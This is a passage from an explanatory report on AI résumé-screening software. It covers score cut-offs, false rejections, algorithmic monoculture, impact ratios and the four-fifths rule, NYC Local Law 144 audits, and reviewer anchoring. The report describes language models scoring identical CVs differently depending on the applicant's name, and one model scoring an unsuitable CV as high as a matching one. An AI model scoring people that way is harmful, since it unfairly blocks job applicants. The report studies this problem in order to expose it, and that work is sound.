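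| Suitable applicants who advance | 55 | 74 | 134 | 156 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 145 | 126 | 66 | 44 |
| Unsuitable applicants who advance | 104 | 85 | 366 | 344 |

A random selection of 159 applicants would include about 32 suitable ones, so the score helps in both cases. However, a cut-off of 75 still rejects most of the suitable applicants. Better software, with a correlation of 0.5 rather than 0.3, would let 19 more of them through. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would let through about 80 more with either correlation, but reviewers would have to read 341 more applications, or just over four for each additional suitable person.

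The cost rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate the value that a cut-off of 75 places on finding another suitable person. At a correlation of 0.5, an applicant who scores exactly 75 has about a 35% chance of being suitable. An employer that rejects applicants just below 75 is therefore acting as if finding another suitable person were worth less than about three times the cost of a review, or roughly £14 if a review costs £5. If the employer actually values it at £50, the cut-off should be about 52, and 704 people would advance. At a correlation of 0.3, the cut-off should be about 41, and nearly 900 would advance. The cut-off is lower for the less valid score in this example because a low score is weaker evidence that someone is unsuitable.

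An employer with ten vacancies has a good reason to read fewer applications, because it doesn't need 704 of them, or even 74 suitable candidates. But having few vacancies doesn't show that the applicants who scored below 75 are unsuitable, and an employer that tells them they are is claiming more than it knows.

The scoring method also affects the trade-off between the two kinds of error. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) compared keyword matching with semantic matching, which looks for similar meanings, in a simulation of 1,000 candidates, half of them qualified. Keyword matching rejected 239 of the 500 qualified candidates, while semantic matching rejected 51. But semantic matching let through about 290 unqualified candidates, compared with about 30 for keyword matching, as estimated from their precision figures of 0.61 and 0.90. The paper recommends using semantic matching to find candidates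 for a reviewer to evaluate, not to accept or reject anyone unattended. The amount of variation in the candidates' wording was a design choice, so the differences may be larger or smaller in real applications.

Some suitable applicants are more likely than others to be falsely rejected. Joe Fuller, who led the 2021 survey of executives mentioned earlier, told Communications of the ACM that screening software had rejected nurses for having no experience of computer programming when they only needed to use a computer. Some adverts for retail clerks listed an average of 30 skills, when in his view four or five attributes predict success. A long list lowers the score of anyone who has the few skills that matter but not the rest.

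### Applicants near the cut-off

The example has so far treated each applicant's score as fixed. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8. The standard error is then 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 points, by the formula in the previous section. An applicant's true score is the average she would get over many scorings. An applicant with a true score of 72 is less than half a standard error below the cut-off and will pass about 33% of the time, while one with a true score of 78 will fail just as often.

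Applicants whose true scores are at least 11 points from the cut-off have less than a 5% chance of being wrongly advanced or rejected. About 360 of the 1,000 applicants are closer than that, so their risk is higher. If the software scored everyone a second time, about 98 of the original 159 would advance again, and 61 others would take the remaining places.

A reliability of 0.8 is lower than the best chatbots achieved when Webster gave them the same CV three times. But scoring one CV repeatedly leaves out other sources of error, such as whether the applicant had described the same career in different words, or had applied a week later, after the vendor had switched to a new model. The correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 already include this error, so it doesn't add to the false rejections in the table. Removing it wouldn't help very much, since a perfectly reliable version of the better score would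 still correlate with suitability at only 0.56.

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, examined the uncertainty in candidates' scores and ranks on a widely used hiring platform. They assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates for each job and a recruiter who sees the top 50. For every candidate, they hid random parts of the profile, rescored it, and repeated this until they had a range of possible scores. They then drew one score per candidate from those ranges, ranked everyone, and repeated the draw many times to find each candidate's possible ranks. For most candidates, these ranks overlapped so much that the researchers called them indistinguishable, although the top performers formed clusters.

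Ordering candidates by their average rank often produced a very different shortlist from ordering them by a single score. The overlap figures for 16 jobs imply that the two top-50 lists shared 41 candidates for a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, 20 for a payroll implementation specialist, 1 for a sales executive and none for a business development manager. For half of the jobs, the lists shared 12 candidates or fewer.

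Those numbers probably overstate how arbitrary the original ranking was. Hiding part of a profile can remove a skill that the job requires, and the score ought to fall then. In the same study, though, the average rank recovered the correct order better in artificial data, where the researchers knew the true ranking and had added noise to the scores. They had no true ranking for the real candidates. The study supports the conclusion that a difference of one place, or of one point at the cut-off, is a poor reason to treat two people differently, which is also the main argument for review bands.

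### Why employers rarely see a false rejection

An employer that hires someone unsuitable finds out within months, but it has no record of how well the suitable applicants it rejected perform, because they work elsewhere. A reviewer who would have been impressed by one of these applicants may never have seen their name.

The shortlist can reassure an employer. With a cut-off of 75 and a correlation of 0.5, nearly half of the 159 people who advance are suitable, compared with a fifth of all applicants. The hiring manager fills ten vacancies from a strong list and doesn't see that 126 suitable people fell below the cut-off. The manager might fill the vacancies just as easily if the score were worthless, because even the lottery supplies 32 suitable people. A manager's satisfaction with the shortlist is therefore weak evidence that the cut-off works well.

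Checking the score against the performance of only the people who advanced can instead make it look less predictive than it is. Everyone in that group scored at least 75, so their scores vary much less than those of all applicants. Under the assumptions of the example, a correlation of 0.5 between score and performance in the full pool falls to about 0.25 among those who advanced. An employer could therefore discard a useful score.

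*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes a hiring platform in Mexico that avoids part of the problem. When a large employer joins, it keeps hiring as usual for a while. New employees take a 42-question psychometric test, and the employer records whether they stay longer than 90 days. The platform trains a model and starts screening with it only after this period. The data from three employers include 8,119 applications with a known outcome, all from before the screening began, so they include low-scoring people. The data have no retention records for the 172,242 later applications. Even the early group includes only people the employers chose to hire.

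An employer has to review applications below the cut-off to count its own false rejections. If it picked 50 of the 841 rejected applications at random and reviewed them properly, it would expect to find seven or eight suitable people, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The review would take about a day at ten minutes per application. It would measure suitability only as a reviewer sees it, but it would give the employer an estimate, which it now lacks.

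### A fixed cut-off drifts when applications change

A cut-off of 75 sets a consistent standard only while a given score reflects the same level of ability. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants polish their CVs with AI and each gains six points without becoming better at the job. With the cut-off still at 75, about 216 people advance instead of 159. The selection rate is 27% for those who polished and 16% for those who didn't. An applicant whose CV would have scored 70 unpolished now passes, while one who scored 74 without AI is rejected.

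Raising the cut-off to bring the number back to 159 solves the employer's workload problem but further disadvantages applicants who wrote their own CVs. The new cut-off is about 78, and these applicants' selection rate falls to 11%, about half that of the others. A top-k shortlist raises the cut-off in this way automatically. If everyone polished their CVs and gained the same six points, raising the cut-off by six would restore the original result exactly. The disadvantage arises because the gains are uneven, and an employer usually can't tell who had help.

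*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows that a signal can lose its value altogether. The study covers coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short projects and send a written proposal with each bid. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before such models were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort and predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job, so employers had good reason to care about it.

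After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals dropped sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results come from a model and depend partly on freelancers competing on price, which most applicants for ordinary jobs don't do. A CV also contains facts that an employer can check. The finding matters most for match scores that reward similarity to the job advert, because applicants can now use AI to produce that similarity with little effort.

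Employers can also cause drift by editing the criteria for a job. HiringThing applies the new criteria only to later applicants and leaves existing scores unchanged, so two people could apply for the same job a day apart and both score 74 under different criteria.

### When many employers use the same scorer

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) suggested that this protection weakens when employers share software. Its "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems built from common parts will fail the same people more often. Researchers call the shared use of one algorithm, or of very similar ones, an algorithmic monoculture.

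Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of employers sharing an algorithm is smaller than it sounds. Suppose every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm and hires the best person still available. The runner-up for one job then gets the next one, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one can change which ten they are.

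They anticipate the objection that employers use fixed cut-offs. If every employer hired everyone above a certain score, separate algorithms would get more people hired, because each applicant would have many chances to score above the cut-off. They reply that this happens only because the assumption implicitly adds jobs. They also doubt that passing the screening stage is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

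This reply is right about the total number of jobs, but it omits how a cut-off changes the pool from which employers hire. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten employers, all with a cut-off of 75 and a score that correlates with suitability at 0.5. If the employers share one scorer, the same 159 people reach all ten reviewers, and 126 suitable applicants reach no reviewer. If they use ten equally good scorers with unrelated errors, only about four suitable applicants reach no reviewer. The language models in the previous section made correlated errors when rating CVs, so the number for ten real vendors' products would probably be between these two.

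If each employer has ten vacancies and fills them all, 100 people get jobs either way. With the shared scorer, however, only 74 suitable people score above the cut-off. The employers have to lower the cut-off, hire some unsuitable people or leave posts empty. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this point. They discuss earlier models in which separate algorithms lead to better hires overall, since a good candidate who scores too low on one algorithm can still score well on another. In one of those models, each employer is better off choosing the more accurate shared algorithm, yet the average quality of hires would be higher if neither did. They add that combining many algorithms into one could recover the loss, but they aren't sure this is practical.

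Sharing a scorer may also leave posts unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models employers that all see the same scores and can each interview a limited number of people. If every employer interviews the highest scorers, they all make offers to the same few applicants, most of whom can accept only one. Employers would do better to spread out, for instance by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skipping the second. With ten employers and very few interviews each, spreading out could produce nearly ten times as many hires. To spread out, however, employers need to know whom their competitors are interviewing, and the results suggest that they can't realistically learn this from their own records.

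The best field evidence on repeated rejection comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, 42% of the applicants for a position fell below that cut-off. The researchers count these applicants as rejected because a position drew about 2,400 applications, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would read the ones pymetrics had not recommended.

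Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own calculation, using each position's actual rejection rate, also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor session could hurt her applications to every employer she tried during that time.

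The data don't show that sharing a vendor caused all of the excess. Ten employers with nothing in common would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejection occurred about as often as chance predicts. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race and gender. With hardly any differences in quality, the rejections would look independent even if the employers had all judged quality the same way. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor's scoring and how much from employers correctly rejecting the same weak applicants.

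The results also don't support the idea of a permanent blacklist. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. No one could apply that widely in practice, so the researchers also simulated people who applied to more positions, but only ones connected with those they had chosen. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The extra applications are a burden for someone out of work, and a recommendation only sends an applicant on to a human reviewer.

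Employers that use the same vendor may still score applicants with different models. On the Mexican platform, all applicants answer the same 42 questions, but each employer has its own model. Alidaee and colleagues rebuilt these models for three employers and scored every later application with all three. Each model predicted well who would stay at its own company, ranking a worker who stayed above one who left at least 85% of the time. Between companies, the rankings had correlations of −0.07 to −0.11, so a low score at one employer was almost no help in predicting an applicant's score at another. Models trained on separate halves of the same company's data had correlations of about 0.4, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement between companies.

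The contrast with pymetrics may come from what the models learned. A pymetrics model separated employees from a general pool of profiles, and the qualities that distinguish employees from that pool could be similar at many companies. The Mexican models separated people who stayed in a particular job from people who left it. Three employers of low-paid service workers are too few to support a general conclusion, but their results show that a vendor can serve many employers without giving an applicant the same result everywhere. However, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, although few applicants happened to apply to two companies with the same model. A false rejection can also repeat without a shared scorer, since one Sprockets setting automatically rejects anyone whom the same employer has rejected before.

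## How a cut-off changes selection rates between groups

When only some applicants polish their CVs with AI, they score higher and are selected at a higher rate than the others under the same cut-off. Likewise, when average scores differ between men and women, or between ethnic groups, the group with the higher average is selected at a higher rate. How unequal the selection rates look depends on where the employer sets the cut-off, even if nobody's score changes.

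### One gap in scores, several impact ratios

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a job. Both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, but the mean is 60 in group A and 55.5 in group B. The scores overlap so much that a randomly chosen member of group B outscores a randomly chosen member of group A about 42% of the time.

The impact ratio is group B's selection rate divided by group A's. For a cut-off $c$, it is

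$$\text{Impact ratio} = \frac{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - 55.5}{15}\right)}{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - 60}{15}\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

| Cut-off | Group A advances | Group B advances | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 | 0.76 |
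| 75 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 0.47 |

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from the mean. Near the top of the scale, a shift of 4.5 points removes a large proportion of the few people left.

The size of the difference between groups also depends on how it is measured. The gap in percentage points is widest near the middle of the scale, but the relative difference in rejection rates is larger at a cut-off of 45 than at 75. At 45, the software rejects 24% of group B and 16% of group A, so members of group B are about one and a half times as likely to be rejected, even though the impact ratio is 0.90. At 75, it rejects 90% and 84%, so the two groups are almost equally likely to be rejected.

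### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose four-fifths rule generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule doesn't define discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

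In the example, the software passes the four-fifths rule at a cut-off of 56, where the ratio of selection rates is 0.804, and fails at 57, where it is 0.794. A vendor's claim that a tool complies with the rule is therefore of little use to an employer unless the vendor also gives the cut-off. An employer can also turn a pass into a fail, or make a fail worse, without considering groups at all. If applications double and the employer raises the cut-off from 75 to 81 to keep its reviewers' workload constant, the ratio drops from 0.61 to 0.55.

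When a group has few applicants, one person can change its impact ratio considerably. In a hypothetical table from New York City's guidance on bias audits, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90.

### How New York City audits a score

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using a covered tool (roughly, one whose output outweighs other considerations) unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the audit's calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

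If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate among the groups. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates what share of each group scored above it, and compares those shares. In both cases, the auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together (Black women, for example).

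In the example, the median of all 1,000 scores is 57.75. About 56% of group A and 44% of group B score higher, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.79. The actual ratio is 0.61 at a cut-off of 75 and 0.90 at a cut-off of 45, but an employer using either cut-off could publish 0.79. The median method counts half of the applicants as advancing, whereas only 13% advance at a cut-off of 75.

Under the rule's wording, the method seems to depend on how the employer has set up the software. If the tool itself rejects everyone below 75, it "selects" candidates, so the audit needs actual selection rates. If the tool only displays a score and a recruiter filters the list at 75, the median method seems to be enough. These calculations are the minimum under the rule, so an auditor may also report the result at the employer's own cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues report that some auditors have given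 results at several cut-offs for one tool.

An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which would have given 55.5/60, or about 0.93, and made the gap look even smaller. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found that comparing averages almost never signalled bias, and argued that the median was better but still inadequate. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they have an interest in more elaborate ones, but anyone can check the mathematics. Suppose two groups both average 50, with standard deviations of 8 and 12. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1.00. At a cut-off of 65, however, 3% of the first group and 11% of the second advance, and the ratio is 0.29.

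Filippi and colleagues also had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that scored people from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. They applied the four-fifths rule to ten scoring models, by gender and by ethnicity, using first the median score and then the real cut-off. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, both methods gave the same result for every group. In three, at least one group passed at the median but failed at the cut-off. For example, one model's ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at 50. In the remaining comparison, Asian candidates failed at the median, with a ratio of 0.799, but passed at the cut-off, with 0.91. The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and a strict one would probably produce more of these differences.

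They recommend using the employer's actual cut-off if there is one. If there isn't, one alternative they give is to calculate the ratio at every possible rejection rate and report the share of those rates at which it reaches 0.8. In this section's example, the ratio reaches 0.8 only when the employer rejects no more than about 46% of applicants, so the reported share would be about 46%. That is more useful to a buyer than a single ratio of 0.79.

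Pooling makes the published figure even less specific. An auditor may combine data from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on others' data, so the median may reflect different jobs and very different applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) also note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An audit of the tool alone would not capture the effect of a reviewer who reads only the top of the list.

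### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that employers must give applicants. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software, as Wright and colleagues (2024) stress in *Null Compliance*.

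The law doesn't require any particular impact ratio. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8 for race or for race combined with sex, and none had one below 0.8 for sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. But neither is a good estimate for hiring software in general. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspect that employers publish favourable audits and withhold the others, since a published disparity could invite a lawsuit that costs more than ignoring the law.

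The audits also left out many applicants. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could be if everyone with missing information belonged to that group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that people with missing information resembled the others, the figure was 28%. A few audits used artificial data, including one that drew applicants' scores from a random-number generator and so provided no information about the tool.

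In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says the review found at least 17 problems among 32 companies where DCWP had flagged only one. It also says the city received only two complaints in two years. Few applicants would know they had reason to complain, since they don't see the score, the cut-off or the other applicants.

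Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP when they wrote in 2025. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that carries out bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and DLA Piper expects more investigations. Both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement. Even strict enforcement wouldn't make the published ratios reflect the employer's cut-off.

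### Group differences in language models' scores

A gap in selection rates among real applicants can arise because the groups' qualifications differ, because the software scores equal qualifications differently, or for both reasons. Researchers isolate the second cause by giving a model the same CV under different names. These tests measure differences in score, but the effect of those differences on selection rates depends on the cut-off. If a model takes three points off every woman's score but the cut-off is so low that everyone passes, the impact ratio is still 1.00. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions about people, therefore records the impact ratio, the decisions that change when only the name changes, and the score penalties that can exist even when decisions look equal.

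Webster also used his three CVs to test for bias. He put 18 names associated with Black, Hispanic and White men and women on each CV, and compared the scores 13 chatbot versions gave with their scores for the same CV without a name. The table shows some of the average differences, in points out of 100, for a well-qualified applicant for an HR manager's job.

| Model | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
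|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +4.2 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0 | −6.4 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | −2.3 | −3.8 | −2.4 | −6.3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Selection depends on the differences between columns. Claude Sonnet 4 added about four points for any name, so a cut-off would affect these groups almost equally if every CV had a name. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored White men about nine points lower than the other groups. But on a CV for a senior fraud-prevention job, it took off 8 points for White women and 21 each for Black women and White men. Webster found no consistent direction in the differences across models and jobs. Some of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's penalty for Black men, were not statistically significant after he corrected for the large number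 of comparisons.

His effect size for Mistral Medium 3's 6.3-point penalty for White men is a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 6.9, when 0.8 usually counts as large. It is so high because the model gave nearly the same score every time it saw the same CV, which made the standard deviation less than one point. Among real applicants, whose scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points, the same penalty would be a *d* of 0.42, which is the figure that predicts what happens at a cut-off.

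Grok 3's row of zeros doesn't show that it was fair, because choosing candidates by lottery would also give an impact ratio close to 1. In another of Webster's tests, Grok 3 gave a fraud manager's CV a score of 92 for the HR job, the same score it gave the CV that matched the job.

Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Prasanna Tambe and others of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns, the models rated women and ethnic minorities slightly above White men, often by a few percentage points. The result persisted when they reworded the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. The study's impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, which is understandable because they compare different people rather than the same CV under different names.

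Webster's review of earlier work includes a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred CVs with White-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. That figure shows how often the preference occurred, but not how many points it added to a score. The review also includes a study by An and colleagues in which several models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

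Even a small difference in scores can matter at a strict cut-off. If a model scored one group three points lower and the standard deviation was 15, the impact ratio would be 0.84 at a cut-off of 60 but 0.73 at 75. The direction of the difference varies so much between models and jobs that an employer can't learn from a published study which group its own software puts at a disadvantage. It would have to run the name test on its own model, prompt and job descriptions. Even then, the test can't detect the effect of career breaks, postcodes or universities, which may differ between groups and remain on the CV when the name is removed.

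### The dispute over remedies

An employer whose cut-off of 75 gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.61 could pass the four-fifths rule by lowering the cut-off to 56 for everyone, but reviewers would have to read 546 applications instead of 128. Group A would also have 59 more people advance than group B, up from 31. The change helps group B only if reviewers then judge people on something other than the score. If they interview the 50 highest scorers, the ratio among those interviewed is about 0.54, lower than the original 0.61.

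Timing can also matter legally. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding promotion exam results because of racial disparities, without strong evidence that using the results would have made the city liable. An employer probably faces less legal risk if it considers impact ratios before anyone applies than if it moves the cut-off after seeing who failed.

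Separate cut-offs would remove the gap without extra reading. With cut-offs of 75 for group A and 70.5 for group B, 15.9% of each group would advance. Whether this is fair depends on why group B scores lower. If the software takes 4.5 points off for a name, then 70.5 in group B represents the same ability as 75 in group A, and a single cut-off holds group B to a higher standard. If the score predicts performance equally well in both groups, separate cut-offs reject a group A candidate with 74 and advance a group B candidate with 71 who will probably do the job slightly less well. Many people also object to treating individuals differently by race or sex, regardless of the statistics.

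During the 1980s, the US federal employment service reported some aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group, a practice called race norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if an employer can prove that its test underrates a group. It is less certain whether a match score computed from a CV counts as such a test, but an employer would take a considerable risk by assuming that it doesn't.

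The remaining option is to change the score itself. To reach a ratio of 0.8 at a cut-off of 75, the employer would have to reduce the gap between the groups from 4.5 points to about 2. Hiding names removes any penalty for the name, but revising the criteria may narrow the gap further. If group B has fewer years of payroll experience on average, and two years are enough for the job, giving full marks for two years narrows the gap and probably makes the score more valid.

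Developers can also train a model to predict performance while limiting group differences, and then apply the same formula to everyone. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of 60 such models, which 26 employers used to assess about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratios were 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers had ties to the company that built the models, and the ratios hold only for the cut-offs they tested, but the results count against the traditional view that an employer must give up much validity to reduce group differences. Critics reply that such corrections can mislead. Webster also cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which models that appeared unbiased after an adjustment to their training data still had a disparity of ten percentage points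 once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

An employer can instead keep the cut-off and argue that the job requires it. US law allows a practice with unequal results if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Evidence that higher scorers perform better supports using the score, but it doesn't justify a cut-off of 75 when 65 would give a higher impact ratio. Under the 1978 guidelines, a cut-off was normally supposed to match what employers expect of an acceptably proficient worker, which is close to what an Angoff panel judges. A cut-off based only on reviewers' capacity or a vendor's default lacks this justification.

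## How reviewers read a match score

An employer that can't justify its cut-off may reply that the score is only advice and that a reviewer makes the decision. This reply is convincing only if the reviewer would notice a wrong score. Wrong scores can be hard to notice because the reviewer often sees the score beside the applicant's name before reading the application.

### How a number on the screen can change a judgement

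Suppose the cut-off is 70 and a reviewer opens an application with a score of 68. She would have rated the CV 80 without seeing the score, but having seen it, she gives the CV 73. This is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A match score is at least related to the applicant, so moving towards it can be reasonable. But the employer may treat the reviewer's 73 as an independent opinion when it is partly based on the match score.

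A sorted list also affects which applications get any attention. The ICO has evidence that hiring managers tend to skip low scorers, but it doesn't show whether the reason is their position far down the list or the low score itself.

A cut-off may also make two similar applicants seem more different than they are. In 1963, the psychologists Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes asked people to judge the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the difference between the two groups. Scores of 69 and 71 differ by less than the likely error in many match scores. But if the software labels one applicant "below threshold" and the other "advance", a reviewer may judge the first to be weak and the second strong.

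Finally, a score can reduce the effort a reviewer puts into checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough, and much of the early research on it concerned pilots. The hiring experiments below test it most directly. They also show that recommendations change people's choices, which could be due to anchoring or deference. None of them varied applicants' positions in a long list or compared applicants just above and below a cut-off, so the evidence here for the effects of list position and cut-offs comes from observation and other fields.

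### Recommendations with a built-in racial bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington gave people recommendations with a set amount of racial bias and measured how often people followed them. They analysed the choices of 528 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were not HR professionals.

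In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Half of the 16 occupations were well-paid jobs that the researchers called high status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half were low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher. Four of the five candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and the organisations they belonged to indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

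The first round had no recommendations. The other rounds came in random order. In these, the software recommended one candidate from each group (neutral), favoured one group moderately, or recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other (severe). To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred White candidates, then copied or reversed that preference. The table shows how often participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group, as estimated by a statistical model of 1,526 rounds.

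| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Other group only | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. The moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates about three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and participants chose White candidates at almost the same rates. They departed noticeably from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then not by much.

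The 90% in the table is the share of choices with a White majority, not the share of White candidates who got an interview. Each choice filled three interview places from four qualified people, so the 90% means White candidates got a place about 95% of the time and the others about 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. Moderate bias in favour of White candidates gives a ratio of 0.71 for high-status jobs, which also fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio without recommendations is 0.99.

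The four main candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The software also never recommended the unqualified man. The results therefore do not show that people would let a bad score overrule clear evidence in a CV. The experiment most resembles the task of a reviewer choosing among similar CVs, which is common near a cut-off. Even a modest bias in the software can then decide who advances.

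Doubts about the software only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only the other group. Hiring experience made no clear difference, although participants most often reported having only a little. Participants who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to follow them more, so Wilson and colleagues suggest investigating the effect of teaching people about AI, which they didn't test.

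Wilson and colleagues tested one intervention, an implicit association test like those used in workplace training on unconscious bias. It takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. People who took it before the résumé task rather than afterwards chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often. The evidence is weak because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons were. They also don't report a significant effect on how closely people followed the recommendations, which is the effect an employer would most want.

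### More accurate software and less careful recruiters

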